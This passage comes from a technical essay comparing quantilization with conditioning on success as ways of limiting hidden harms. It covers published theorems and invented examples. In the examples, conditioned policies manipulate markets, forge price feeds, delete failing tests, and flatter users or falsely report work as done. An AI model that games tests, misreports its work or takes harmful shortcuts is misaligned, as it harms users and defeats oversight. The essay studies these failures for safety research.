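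Conditioning multiplies an action's probability by at most the highest P(E|a) divided by q. If no action is certain to reach the cut-off, this factor is below 1/q, and the conditioned policy has a tighter worst-case limit on hidden cost than the q-quantilizer. The limit is tighter only because the policy stays closer to the base policy, and conditioning may still have shifted probability toward worse actions.

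Taylor's optimality theorem does not extend to conditioning, because its proof depends on the quantilizer giving every action above the threshold the largest probability the density bound permits. Conditioning gives such an action only the fraction P(E|a) of that maximum and gives the rest to other actions. The conditioned policy is therefore one of the policies the theorem compares with the quantilizer, and it can't do better.

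Conditioning still does worse than quantilizing if we match the two on safety instead of on q. In the A/B example, the conditioned policy and a 0.5-quantilizer both have a worst-case cost factor of 2, but the conditioned policy earns 10 and the quantilizer earns 50. Imitation has a factor of 1 and earns 30, so conditioning on the top 5% is less safe than imitation and also earns less.

### What conditioning on success optimizes

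If conditioning doesn't generally maximize expected utility under the density bound, it might do so under another constraint. Russo identified such a constraint for the case where an attempt either succeeds or fails and the designers care only about success. An action's expected utility is then its success rate, s(a). If the base distribution γ has success rate s̄, the conditioned policy takes action a with probability γ(a)·s(a)/s̄.

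Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, had already derived this reweighting and shown that it never performs worse than the behavior it starts from. The size of the gain takes one line of algebra. The new success rate is the average of s(a) under the new probabilities, so

Σ γ(a)·s(a)²/s̄ = s̄ + Var(s)/s̄,

where Var(s) is the variance of the success rates when actions come from the base distribution. As a fraction of the old success rate, the gain is Var(s)/s̄². Russo calls this quantity action-influence. It is zero if every action succeeds equally often, and large if the choice of action makes a large difference to success.

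The same number measures how far conditioning moves the policy from the base distribution γ. The chi-squared divergence between a policy p and γ is the average, under γ, of (p(a)/γ(a) − 1)². For the conditioned policy, p(a)/γ(a) is s(a)/s̄, so the divergence is also Var(s)/s̄². Relative improvement, policy change and action-influence are therefore equal. Russo proves a version of this identity for every state in a longer decision process, where improvement is the gain from changing only the current action.

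The chess player's other openings, treated as a single action, win 37.8% of the time, compared with 60% for the gambit. Conditioning on a win raises the gambit's share from 10% to 15%, as before, and the win rate from 40% to 41.1%, a relative gain of 2.8%. The action-influence and the chi-squared divergence are both 0.028. A quantilizer with the same q of 0.4 would play the gambit in 25% of games and win 43.3% of its games overall.

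Russo's main theorem describes the conditioned policy as the solution to a trust-region problem, in which an algorithm looks for the best policy within a limited distance of the current one. For a single decision, it states that no policy whose chi-squared divergence from γ is at most the action-influence has a higher success rate. To see why, write the gain of any policy p as the average under γ of

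(p(a)/γ(a) − 1)·(s(a) − s̄).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average is at most the standard deviation of s times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. Under the constraint, that square root is at most the standard deviation of s divided by s̄, so the gain is at most Var(s)/s̄, which is the gain from conditioning.

The quantilizer and the conditioned policy are thus optimal under different limits on the ratio p(a)/γ(a). Taylor limits its largest value, and Russo's theorem limits its average squared distance from 1. A designer sets the quantilizer's limit by choosing q, but the radius of Russo's trust region comes from the data and can be tiny.

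Russo's two-armed bandit shows how tiny the gain from conditioning on success can be. The policy makes a single choice between two options with uncertain payoffs, called arms. One arm succeeds with probability 0.495 and the other with probability 0.505, and the base distribution pulls each half the time. Conditioning on success changes the probabilities of pulling them to 0.495 and 0.505, which raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005. Always pulling the better arm would give 0.505, so conditioning closes 1% of the gap. A 0.5-quantilizer, which keeps the same fraction of the base distribution, always pulls the better arm and so closes the whole gap.

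Success rates lie between 0 and 1, so their variance is at most s̄(1 − s̄), and action-influence is at most 1/s̄ − 1. It reaches this maximum only if the exact requirement is met, meaning that every action either always succeeds or always fails. The conditioned policy is then a quantilizer with q = s̄. Dividing action-influence by its maximum gives the share of the variation in success that the choice of action explains. This share is 1 for the original five plans with a cut-off of 4, about 0.02 for the chess player and 0.0001 for the bandit.

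An operator can measure this without new trials. Russo points out that the chi-squared divergence depends only on the probabilities that the base model and the conditioned model assign, so the operator can compare the two models to estimate how much improvement to expect. The comparison has to include the probabilities of all actions, because using only the actions that occurred in successful attempts biases the estimate. It also assumes that the models have learned those probabilities accurately.

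Russo calls conditioning on success conservative, partly because chi-squared divergence strongly penalizes actions that were rare in the base distribution. Many reinforcement learning methods instead limit the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the probability ratio. If an action has a base probability of one in a million, a policy with a divergence limit of 1 could raise that probability to about 0.001 under chi-squared, and to about 0.095 under the version of KL that averages over the new policy's actions.

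For an action with a base probability of one in a million, even a chi-squared limit of 1 permits a thousandfold increase, which is little protection if the action is catastrophic. A 0.5-quantilizer can also have a chi-squared divergence of 1, but the density bound keeps its probability of taking the action to at most two in a million. The conditioned policy satisfies the density bound too, which is a stronger reason than the chi-squared limit to consider it cautious about rare actions.

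### Conditioning more than once

Conditioning again on the same cut-off changes the policy again when outcomes involve chance, but not when they are certain. Russo asked whether repeated rounds might stall. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, proved that, under mild conditions on the decision process, repeated conditioning converges to the best performance possible using actions the initial policy sometimes takes.

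For a single decision, their formula makes the probability of action a after k rounds proportional to γ(a)·s(a)^k. The number of rounds needed to come within ε of the best success rate grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, but it is large when the second-best action is nearly as good as the best. In Russo's bandit, each round multiplies the odds of choosing the better arm by 0.505/0.495, or about 1.02, so it takes 230 rounds for the probability of choosing that arm to reach 99%.

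Brun and Sun suggest that slow convergence can be an advantage because it avoids drastic changes in behavior. But repeated conditioning still converges to a maximizer restricted to the base distribution's support, and each round loosens the density bound by another factor of 1/s̄, where s̄ is recomputed from the current policy. Suppose a human trader manipulates the market once in 1,000 decisions, manipulation meets the profit target 90% of the time, and everything else meets it 50% of the time. One round of conditioning raises the rate of manipulation from 0.1% to 0.18%, and twelve rounds raise it to 54%.

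At one extreme of this process, the system collects new attempts after every small training step instead of fitting the conditioned policy fully to one set of records. Russo shows that imitating successes then becomes REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that directly increases expected reward. Taylor's bound doesn't cover such a process because it assumes a fixed base distribution.

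When a system pursues several goals, the guarantee of improvement is relative to the behavior that produced the records, which may be a mixture of policies. Eysenbach and colleagues give a bandit example with two goals and a separate starting policy for each. The method pools both policies' attempts and then conditions on each goal. The resulting policies earn about 13% less reward than the starting ones, because pooling loses more than conditioning gains. In a second bandit, with three actions and three goals, repeating the procedure finds the best policy for one goal but leaves the policies for the other two worse than at the start. To correct this, the researchers divide the conditioned policy by the pooled one, which isolates the effect of conditioning, and apply that ratio to the goal's own policy.

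### A cut-off as a stand-in for the score

These results apply when the goal is itself a yes-or-no event. They don't show that conditioning on a high score raises the average score. If someone must repay a debt of 100 tomorrow and anything less is useless, the goal is to reach 100. A is then the better action, and conditioning on a payoff of 100 correctly selects it. But if the person wants the highest average payoff, "at least 100" is only a proxy for that goal.

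The difference shows up in the formula for the gain. For any event E with probability q, conditioning changes expected utility by

Σ γ(a)·(P(E|a)/q − 1)·U(a) = Cov(U(a), P(E|a))/q,

where Cov is the covariance over actions drawn from the base distribution. If success is the goal, U(a) and P(E|a) are the same quantity, and the covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance, which can't be negative. If E is a cut-off on a score with many possible values, the two quantities differ and the covariance can have either sign. In the A/B example, with a cut-off of 100, the covariance is −1. Dividing by 0.05 gives a change of −20, which takes the average from 30 to 10.

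Random labeling can turn a score into successes and failures without changing the goal. Russo rescales the score to lie between 0 and 1 and labels each attempt a success with probability equal to its rescaled score, so an attempt scoring 0.7 has a 70% chance of being labeled a success. An action's success rate then equals its average rescaled score, and the guarantee of improvement applies. Eysenbach and colleagues had earlier used a similar random labeling to show that conditioning can reproduce reward-weighted regression, an older method that imitates actions in proportion to their rewards. In the A/B example, conditioning on success under these labels chooses A with probability 1/6 and B with probability 5/6, which raises the average payoff to 43.3.

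Russo uses this labeling as the standard for judging any proxy. The gain from conditioning on a proxy, divided by the gain from the random labels, equals the product of two terms:

- the square root of the proxy's action-influence divided by that of the random labels;
- the correlation, over actions, between the average score and the chance of meeting the proxy.

A proxy helps if it separates actions more sharply than the average score does and still puts them in roughly the right order. For A and B, a cut-off of 50 gives a first term of 1.23 and a correlation of +1, while a cut-off of 100 gives a first term of 1.5 and a correlation of −1. The higher cut-off separates the actions more sharply but ranks them in the wrong order.

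Russo's example with 100 arms shows the same trade-off as the cut-off rises. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, 99 of the arms each average 0.5, with most rewards near 0 or 1. The remaining arm averages 0.9, and its rewards are usually close to that. The base distribution gives every arm equal probability. Russo found that moderately high cut-offs improve average reward much more than the random labels do, and that very high ones reduce it. The approximate figures below are calculated from the reward distributions.

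| Conditioning event | Fraction q | Probability of the best arm | Average reward | Average reward of a q-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1% | 0.504 | 0.504 |
| Random success label | 0.50 | 1.8% | 0.507 | 0.508 |
| Reward above 0.8 | 0.30 | 3.0% | 0.512 | 0.513 |
| Reward above 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.2% | 0.501 | 0.557 |

The best arm exceeds 0.8 in 92% of pulls, while an ordinary arm does so in about 30%. Conditioning on that cut-off comes close to the quantilizer because the best arm almost meets the requirement for an exact match. Ordinary arms sometimes exceed the cut-off too, but this doesn't matter for expected reward because they all have the same average. However, the best arm exceeds 0.99 in only 1.5% of pulls, compared with about 7% for an ordinary arm, whose rewards cluster at the extremes. Conditioning starts to do harm at a cut-off of about 0.97. From that point, conditioning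 on a higher cut-off makes the policy avoid the best arm, while a quantilizer with a similar q would pull it even more often.

A cut-off also makes Russo's diagnostic unreliable. When success is the goal, a large change in the policy indicates a large improvement. In the A/B example, the chi-squared divergence is 0.44 with the random labels and 1 with the cut-off of 100, so the policy changes more when its average payoff falls. To detect the problem, an operator needs to know each action's average score, which a quantilizer would have used to rank the actions.

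## Chance between successive decisions

When an agent makes only one decision, chance can make a conditioned policy less useful than a quantilizer, but it can't make the policy violate the density bound. If the agent acts again after seeing how chance turned out, the policy can also exceed the density bound by an arbitrarily large factor.

### Copying the actions but not the luck

Successful attempts tend to involve good luck as well as good choices. A policy trained on them can copy the choices but "cannot re-create the luck", because the environment makes new draws at the usual odds when the policy acts. Russo therefore distinguishes how often a state occurs in successful records from how often it occurs when the conditioned policy acts.

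A state's frequency in the successful records equals its frequency in all the records, multiplied by the success rate from that state and divided by the overall success rate. A common state from which people rarely succeed is therefore almost absent from the successful records.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. A trader with a profit target opens a position, sees how the market moves, and then acts again. The choice of opening position makes no difference. The market rises with probability 0.1, and any second action then meets the target. It falls with probability 0.9, and the trader can then meet the target only by manipulating the market. The human manipulates one falling market in 1,000 and never a rising one.

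The human meets the target with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.1009, so q = 0.1009 and the density bound allows a factor of 1/q ≈ 9.9. Manipulation occurs in 0.0009 of all attempts and in 0.0009/0.1009 ≈ 0.0089 of the successful ones. Sampling whole trajectories from the successful records would therefore satisfy the bound.

A policy that conditions each action on success opens a position, and nine times out of ten the market then falls. The model predicts what the trader does next, given that the market is falling and the attempt meets the target. Every record that fits both conditions contains manipulation, so the policy manipulates whenever the market falls.

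| | Human | Successful records | Conditioned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market rises | 0.1 | 0.991 | 0.1 |
| Market falls | 0.9 | 0.0089 | 0.9 |
| Trader manipulates | 0.0009 | 0.0089 | 0.9 |
| Trader meets the target | 0.1009 | 1 | 1 |

The policy manipulates 1,000 times as often as the human. If each manipulation has a hidden cost of 500, the expected hidden cost is 0.45 for the human and 450 for the conditioned policy. Taylor's limit of k/q would be only about 4.5.

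The failure gets worse when the human takes the shortcut less often. If the human manipulated in only one falling market out of a million, q would still be about 0.1 and the policy would manipulate in 90% of attempts, a million times as often as the human. A quantilizer is protected from bad actions when they are rare in the base distribution, but this policy is not protected unless the human never takes them.

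### Where the telescoping product breaks

In a deterministic environment, the conditioned policy's adjustments multiply to 1/q because each action's chance of success equals the chance of success from the history it leads to. When chance intervenes, P(E|h_t,a_t) is only the average of P(E|h_{t+1}) over the possible next observations. Define the luck of a draw as the ratio between the two:

L_t = P(E|h_{t+1})/P(E|h_t,a_t).

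Luck averages 1 over the environment's draws. It is above 1 when an observation raises the chance of success and below 1 when it lowers it. Multiplying the policy's adjustments over T steps, as before, shows that if the last action settles the outcome, a successful trajectory becomes

1/(q·L₁·L₂·…·L_{T−1})

times as likely under the conditioned policy as under the base distribution. The factor is at most 1/q if the luck values multiply to at least 1, and it exceeds 1/q otherwise. In the trader's case, a falling market cuts the chance of success from 0.1009 to 0.001, so L is about 0.0099 and the factor is 1,000.

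The effect of bad luck compounds over repeated rounds. If the trader has to meet the target in two such rounds in a row, q is about 0.01, and under the density bound the conditioned policy could manipulate in both rounds at most 98 times as often as the human. It does so 81% of the time, which is a million times as often as the human.

Conditioning whole trajectories avoids this because it also multiplies the probability of each environmental draw by its luck, so the market rises in 99.1% of the successful records. No trading policy can make the market rise that often, so an agent with a single attempt cannot sample from the top fraction of trajectories.

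An agent is better placed if it can start over with a new market after a failed attempt. Suppose it imitates the human throughout each attempt and discards the failures. The first successful attempt then has exactly the distribution in the middle column of the table. If the attempts are independent and their harms add up, Taylor's limit also covers the harm done in discarded attempts. There are 1/q attempts on average, each with expected harm k, so the expected total is k/q.

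A student model trained on the successful attempts loses this protection. In the trader's case, manipulation is about 100 times as common in even a perfect student's attempts as in those the filter accepts.

### A fixed cut-off selects a different fraction in each state

The failure also shows up in P(E|h), the denominator in the conditioned policy's formula. This is the fraction of outcomes from history h onward that the cut-off selects.

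The trader's cut-off selects 10.09% of outcomes at the start, 100% after a rise and 0.1% after a fall. After a rise, the policy therefore imitates the human exactly, and it departs furthest from the human after a fall.

The fraction also changes during an episode in a deterministic environment. However, the policy's earlier choices there offset the large factors that follow, as with the digit generator. The trading policy makes no such choice before the market falls.

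A weaker bound still holds at each decision. At history h, no action becomes more than 1/P(E|h) times as likely as under the base distribution. An operator who knows only the overall q can't tell how weak that bound will become. But a model that predicts outcomes can estimate P(E|h) during the episode, and a sharp fall in the estimate is a warning that the policy is about to depart from the base distribution.

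The operator could instead hold the fraction constant by asking at each step for the best tenth of the outcomes still reachable. After a fall, the trading policy would manipulate with probability 0.01, or 0.009 overall, which is ten times the human rate. The factor stays at ten here because only one decision matters. Over many decisions the factors of ten multiply, as they did when the digit generator's target was reset during the episode.

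### What the success rate leaves out

These results seem to conflict with Russo's claim that exact success conditioning can't cause dangerous distribution shift, meaning a harmful change in the situations the policy encounters and how it acts in them. The claim rests on a theorem that, from every state, the conditioned policy succeeds at least as often as the base policy. The trader example satisfies the theorem, since its success rate rises from 10.09% to 100%. But the theorem covers only the success the designers chose to measure. Taylor's bound was meant for harms that this measure leaves out, which can grow without limit while the success rate improves.

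Russo's trust region limits how far the policy moves, but it weights the divergence at each state by how often that state appears in the successful records. A falling market has a weight of 0.0089, although the conditioned policy encounters one in 90% of attempts. The chi-squared divergence in a falling market is 999, and multiplying it by the weight gives 8.9. This equals the relative improvement in the success rate, as it must under Russo's identity.

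The weighting can also hide the change from an operator. Russo proposes estimating the total divergence from successful attempts held out of training. A sample of 100 such attempts will include no falling market 41% of the time. The estimate would then be zero, and an operator could conclude that conditioning has hardly changed the policy.

The closest published counterpart to the trader example is a ratio in theorems about imperfect training. The ratio is a state's frequency under the conditioned policy divided by its frequency in the selected records. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, assume a limit on this ratio when they bound how much return a policy loses by imitating the top fraction imperfectly. Russo uses the ratio's largest value, M, for a similar bound on the success rate.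 The printed definition of M inverts the ratio, but the proof uses the form given here.

In a deterministic environment with a common start, M is 1. For the trader it is 0.9/0.0089, or about 101, which makes Russo's bound on the effect of a given training error ten times looser. Both theorems concern lost performance, but the trader example shows that the same mismatch also matters for hidden costs, even when training is perfect.

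### Nearly deterministic environments

Many tasks involve only a little chance. For these tasks, Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that, under three assumptions, conditioning on the return comes close to how it behaves in a deterministic task. They consider episodes of H steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and a policy conditioned on a return exactly equal to a target f.

- **Return coverage:** from every starting state, the base distribution achieves the target return with probability at least α.
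- **Near-determinism:** for every state and action there is one expected reward and next state, and the probability that either differs is at most ε. The starting state may still be random.
- **Consistent targets:** after each reward, the target for the rest of the episode falls by the amount received.

The average target then exceeds the policy's average return by at most

ε(1/α + 2)H².

Chance enters the proof in two ways. An episode leaves its expected path with probability at most εH, and this can lower the return by at most H, which contributes εH² to the error. The rest of the error comes from the telescoping product, which now cancels only approximately. Each step adds an error of up to ε divided by a probability that may be as small as α, plus another ε for the chance of an unexpected next state. Over H steps, with a return of at most H, this contributes ε(1/α + 1)H².

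An appendix proves the same bound for a cut-off, with α as the chance of reaching it. For the top tenth of outcomes from a single starting state, α is 0.1 and the bound is 12εH². With ten steps (H = 10) and ε = 0.0001, the average return is at most 0.12 below the cut-off, on a scale from 0 to 10. With ε = 0.01, the bound is 12, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the whole scale.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues use examples to show that the dependence on ε/α is unavoidable. In one, the base distribution chooses equally between a sure reward of 1 − ε and a gamble that pays 1 with probability ε and otherwise 0. Conditioning on a return of 1 always selects the gamble, because the sure reward never equals 1. With ε = 0.01, the policy averages 0.01, while the sure reward is 0.99. The environment is close to deterministic, but α is only ε/2, so the bound does not rule out this loss. Lowering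 the target to 1 − ε fixes the problem.

In another example, no choice of target return fixes the problem. A good action gives a reward of 1 with probability 1 − ε, a bad action gives a reward of 1 with probability ε, and otherwise the reward is 0. Under the base distribution, the good action has probability only ε. Given a return of 1, the two actions are equally likely, because each is taken and rewarded with probability ε(1 − ε). The conditioned policy therefore averages 0.5, while always taking the good action would average 1 − ε.

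This second example counts against conditioning as a way to find the best policy, but hardly at all against conditioning as a substitute for quantilizing. With ε = 0.01, the event has probability 0.0198, and a quantilizer with that q averages about 0.505. The base distribution rarely takes the good action, which limits the quantilizer as well as conditioning. In the first example, by contrast, a quantilizer with q equal to the probability of the conditioning event always takes the sure reward.

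Both examples involve a single decision, and the theorem concerns only returns. Near-determinism doesn't preserve the density bound in the same way. If the trader's market instead rises with probability 0.99, the human meets the target in just over 99% of attempts, so 1/q is about 1.01 and conditioning looks almost like plain imitation. But the human manipulates once in 100,000 attempts, and the conditioned policy manipulates once in 100. The factor is still 1,000, however rare a falling market becomes.

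As the probability of a fall shrinks, so does the absolute probability of manipulation, which can't exceed it. If the worst possible harm is C and a fall has probability ε, manipulation adds at most εC to the expected harm. Near-determinism is therefore reassuring when harm has a known upper limit. The guarantee from Taylor's theorem is stronger because it needs no such limit, but it holds here only when ε is exactly zero.

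*On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to repeated training. Upside-down reinforcement learning trains a policy to predict actions from a command, such as a goal and the number of steps left. It then collects new attempts with that policy and trains again. The paper studies finite environments with unlimited data. A goal can be a total return if the state keeps a running total of the rewards.

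They prove that in a deterministic environment, every round from the first onward gives a policy that reaches any goal in the relevant set with certainty. They also prove that the success rate is continuous in the transition probabilities at any deterministic environment, so after any fixed number of rounds, a small enough amount of chance lowers the success rate only slightly. Continuity can fail at environments that are not deterministic, and in one of their examples, the limit of the success rate depends on the direction from which the environment approaches a particular set of transition probabilities.

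The policy is less stable than the success rate. As the environment approaches determinism, the total probability of the optimal actions approaches 1, but from the second round onward the split among them can jump. The split doesn't matter if success is the only goal, but a quantilizer has to keep successful actions in their base proportions, since one of them may be the rare action with a hidden harm. Convergence to perfect success is therefore no evidence that the policy has become a quantilizer.

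Štrupl and colleagues prove stability for unlimited rounds in two special cases, one where the starting distribution covers all the states and commands that matter, and one where each of these has only one optimal action. The general case remains open, but they prove a general result for a variant that mixes some uniformly random action into the policy every round. This variant has a drawback for a designer who cares about hidden costs, because uniform mixing gives some probability to actions the human would never take.

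### Quantilizing a decision process

Conditioning doesn't give a quantilizer when chance intervenes between decisions. To get one, Vanessa Kosoy starts from the worst-case guarantee instead of a ranking of actions. The setting is a decision process with finitely many states and actions and known transition probabilities. Each state has a known reward and an unknown penalty. The designers know only that the penalty is never negative and that its average under the base policy is at most k.

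For any candidate policy, suppose an adversary chooses the worst penalty consistent with that limit. Kosoy calls a policy quantilal if it has the highest average reward after subtracting this worst-case penalty. As in a single decision, the adversary does best by putting the whole penalty on the state whose frequency the policy has raised most. A quantilal policy therefore maximizes

average reward − k × (largest ratio of a state's frequency under the policy to its frequency under the base policy).

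The averages are taken over time and can give earlier steps more weight. A quantilal policy cannot in general be described as a top fraction of the base distribution, because the environment fixes some of the frequencies, such as how often the market falls. If a policy could produce any distribution over states, the solution would again be a top fraction.

Let x be the probability that the trader manipulates in a falling market, and count only the state at the end of the episode. The trader meets the target with probability 0.1 + 0.9x, and for x of at least 0.001 the largest frequency ratio is 1,000x. If meeting the target is worth 1, raising x is therefore worthwhile only when k is below 0.0009. Above that value, the quantilal policy imitates the human.

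Kosoy also describes a nearly equivalent version that fixes the limit on worst-case cost in advance. With the limit set at the same factor of 9.9 that the density bound allows, the policy manipulates in about 1% of falling markets, or 0.89% of all attempts. It meets the target in 10.9% of attempts, compared with 10.1% for the human and 100% for the conditioned policy. Almost all of the conditioned policy's apparent advantage comes from manipulation that the bound would rule out.

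A quantilal policy usually has to act at random, as an ordinary quantilizer does, but its action probabilities need to depend only on the current state and the time. If the weights on later steps shrink by a constant factor at each step, they need to depend only on the state. Kosoy shows that a computer can find such a policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem. The main practical obstacle is that the method requires the environment's transition probabilities and the base policy's state frequencies.

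The guarantee covers penalties that are assigned to individual states and summed over time. If harm comes from a combination of steps, the state has to record enough of the history to show that the combination occurred. Recording the full history is enough, but the number of states grows very quickly with the length of the episode.

A simpler safeguard for a conditioned policy is to cap the ratio of a trajectory's probability under that policy to its probability under the base model. The environment's probabilities cancel in this ratio, leaving the product of the action ratios p(a|h)/γ(a|h). An operator with access to both models can keep a running product and limit the next action's probability whenever the product would exceed the chosen cap. This restores the density bound for whole trajectories if the base model is exact, though it doesn't generally give the most useful policy under that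 bound.

### Tools and users

When a language model works as an agent, tools and users add text that the model didn't write. Each piece can, by luck, raise or lower the chance of success.

The tool doesn't have to be random. A file's contents are fixed, but the history doesn't show what they are until the agent opens it. Before then, the model's chance of success is an average over what the file might contain, and reading the file raises or lowers that chance. A drop caused by the file's contents has the same effect in the formula for the product as a drop caused by a random event.

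Suppose a coding agent is conditioned on all the tests passing, and it encounters an unusually hard bug. Programmers who met such bugs fixed them properly 0.5% of the time, deleted the failing test 1% of the time, and otherwise gave up. Two thirds of the attempts that ended with every test passing therefore involved deleting the test. The conditioned policy deletes it with the same probability, about 67 times the programmers' rate. If most bugs in the records are easy, the overall q might be 0.5 or higher, and this increase could not be detected from q alone.

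Users create the same difficulty. If success means a high rating and the user's second message is angry, few similar conversations will have succeeded, and in many of those the assistant may have flattered the user or falsely said the work was done. A policy conditioned on a high rating gives such replies as often as they occur among those few successes.

Restarting helps only with chance events that can turn out differently on the next attempt. A new attempt may get past a failed network connection, but the hard bug will still be in the file. An agent that imitates the programmers and keeps restarting until the tests pass will also end up deleting the test two times out of three. Limiting the number of attempts prevents this. If the agent gives up after ten failures, the chance that it deletes the test is at most 10%, or ten times the programmers' rate.

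## Errors in the base model and unsafe base behavior

So far we have assumed that the model reproduces the base distribution γ exactly and that people's expected hidden cost k is small. Either assumption can fail in a real system. If the system's model γ̂ gives some actions the wrong probability, Taylor's limit of k/q no longer holds for the system's behavior. If the model is accurate but the people it imitates do too much harm, the limit holds but is too high to be useful. Better training helps only with the first problem.

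### How conditioning magnifies a model's error

Training a predictive model reduces KL(γ‖γ̂), which is the average of ln(γ/γ̂) over what people actually do. Natural logarithms give the result in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Let γ and γ̂ cover whole trajectories, including their outcomes, and let q and q̂ be the probabilities they give the threshold event E. The chain rule for KL divergence splits the total error into three parts:

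KL(γ‖γ̂) = KL(q‖q̂) + q·KL(γ(·|E)‖γ̂(·|E)) + (1 − q)·KL(γ(·|not E)‖γ̂(·|not E)).

The first part compares the two estimates of how often E happens. None of the parts can be negative, so

KL(γ(·|E)‖γ̂(·|E)) ≤ KL(γ‖γ̂)/q.

An error of 0.01 nats in the base model can therefore become as large as 1 nat after conditioning at q = 0.01. By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities that two distributions with divergence D assign to any event differ by at most √(D/2). Conditioning raises this limit from 0.07 to 0.71.

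The divergence gets close to 1 nat only if nearly all of the model's error lies in the top fraction. If the model is equally wrong everywhere, conditioning leaves the error at 0.01. But the error is quite likely to be concentrated in the top fraction, because only qN of the N training records come from there, and the model has to extrapolate the rest of that fraction from ordinary attempts.

The model's error can also affect q̂. With the same error of 0.01 nats, the model could give E a probability of about 0.0016 instead of 0.01. Conditioning would then multiply some of the model's probabilities by about 630, when the operator expected a factor of at most 100.

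### An act that people never take

Suppose no human trader would ever forge the exchange's price feed, but the model gives forgery a probability of 0.0001 and is otherwise exact. Forgery always meets the cut-off, and the model assigns a total probability of 0.001 to meeting it. Conditioned on meeting the cut-off, the policy forges with probability 0.0001/0.001 = 0.1.

The density bound holds here, but only relative to the model γ̂. Forgery is 1,000 times as likely as under γ̂, which is the maximum that q̂ = 0.001 allows. The increase relative to people is infinite because their probability of forgery is zero.

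The mistake is very hard to detect from the training loss, which it raises by only 0.0001 nats. An operator who reads 10,000 samples from the unconditioned model has a 37% chance of seeing no forgery. Even after conditioning, KL(γ(·|E)‖γ̂(·|E)) is only 0.105 nats, because it averages over what people do and people never forge. The reverse divergence, which averages over what the policy does, is infinite.

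Even a well-trained model can give forgery a probability of 0.0001. Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every possible rate as equally likely beforehand, gives an act absent from N records a probability of 1/(N + 2), or about 0.0001 for 10,000 records. If ten of those records met the cut-off, forgery is about as likely as any one of the ten. Training a student on the ten successes alone doesn't help, since the same rule then gives forgery a probability of 1/12.

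The cost bound can be repaired if harm has a known maximum C. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that γ and γ̂ give to any set of actions. The expected hidden cost under the model is at most k + δC, so after conditioning it is at most

(k + δC)/q̂.

With k = 0.01, C = 1,000, δ = 0.0001 and q̂ = 0.001, the limit is 110, compared with 10 for an exact model. The error term accounts for the other 100 even though δ is tiny, and without a maximum C there is no limit.

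### Guarantees for finite data

Two published theorems carry this kind of analysis over to policies that act many times. In the first, Brandfonbrener and colleagues compare a learned return-conditioned policy with the exact one. Let L be the average KL divergence between the exact and learned action probabilities, taken over the states and returns in the records. They assume that the exact policy visits no state more than R times as often as the records do. They also assume that from every state the base distribution achieves the target return with probability at least α. Over H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the learned policy's average return then falls short of the exact policy's by at most

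(R/α)·H²·√(2L).

With ten steps, R = 1 and α = 0.1, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 1 on a scale of 10 requires L to be below 5 × 10⁻⁷ nats. This limit is so strict partly because the proof takes a square root before dividing by α. Taking the square root after the division gives H²·√(2RL/α) and allows L to be ten times as large, in line with the chain-rule bound.

The requirement on α is harder to relax because it applies to every state the policy might reach. In the earlier trading example, α is only 0.001 because people rarely meet the target after the market falls.

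In a corollary, part of the bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of records, so halving that part takes sixteen times as many records. Another term, for whatever the chosen class of models can't represent, doesn't shrink with data. α can also be very small. In one deterministic example with episodes of H steps, conditioning favors the better first action only if the target return exceeds H/2. The base distribution achieves such returns so rarely that learning the policy takes on the order of 10^(H/2) trajectories, or ten billion for 20 steps. A quantilizer with a moderate q would also usually take the worse first action here, so the example is stronger evidence against using conditioning to find the best policy than against using it to quantilize.

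Russo proves that if a policy's prediction loss on successful trajectories exceeds the exact conditioned policy's by Δ, their success rates differ by at most √(MΔ/2), where M is the mismatch ratio from the previous section. The bound has no 1/q factor because Δ counts errors only on successful records, of which there are only qN to learn from. In a deterministic environment with a common start, M is 1, and an excess loss of 0.02 nats guarantees a success rate within 0.1 of the exact policy's. For the trader, M is about 101, so the same excess loss gives a bound slightly above 1, which is uninformative because success rates can never differ by more than 1.

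Neither theorem would reveal that the forger commits forgery in one attempt out of ten. Its excess loss on successful records is 0.105 nats, so Russo's bound allows a gap in success rates of up to 0.23. The actual gap is zero because forgery always succeeds.

### Simple behavior that no demonstrator showed

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, found the same weakness in a common way of training chatbots. Reinforcement learning raises the system's reward, while a limit on KL(new policy‖base model) keeps the new policy close to a base model trained to predict people. That training makes KL(people‖base model) small. They first show that these two facts together put no limit on KL(new policy‖people), the quantity that matters for safety. The proof is essentially the forgery example. If people never take an act, but the base model and the new policy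 both take it occasionally, KL(new policy‖people) is infinite.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal predictor, Solomonoff induction, which considers every computer program that could have produced the data and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. For any program that describes the demonstrators, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and from then on pursues reward. Both programs fit all past data equally well, so if the switch takes n extra bits to describe, the longer program keeps at least 2⁻ⁿ of the shorter one's weight, however many demonstrations there are. A policy can therefore switch to near-optimal reward-seeking after the event with a KL divergence from the predictor of only roughly n bits.

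More data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have not yet happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

How much this threatens a conditioned policy depends on q. A switch of 13 bits has a weight of about 1 in 8,000, and conditioning at q = 0.001 could raise that to 12%. A switch of 100 bits has a weight of about 10⁻³⁰, which no ordinary q would make dangerous. A policy that obeys the density bound has a KL divergence from its base model of at most ln(1/q), or 6.9 nats at q = 0.001. A reinforcement learner with a higher KL limit can move further from the base model, and it searches for high-reward behavior within that limit.

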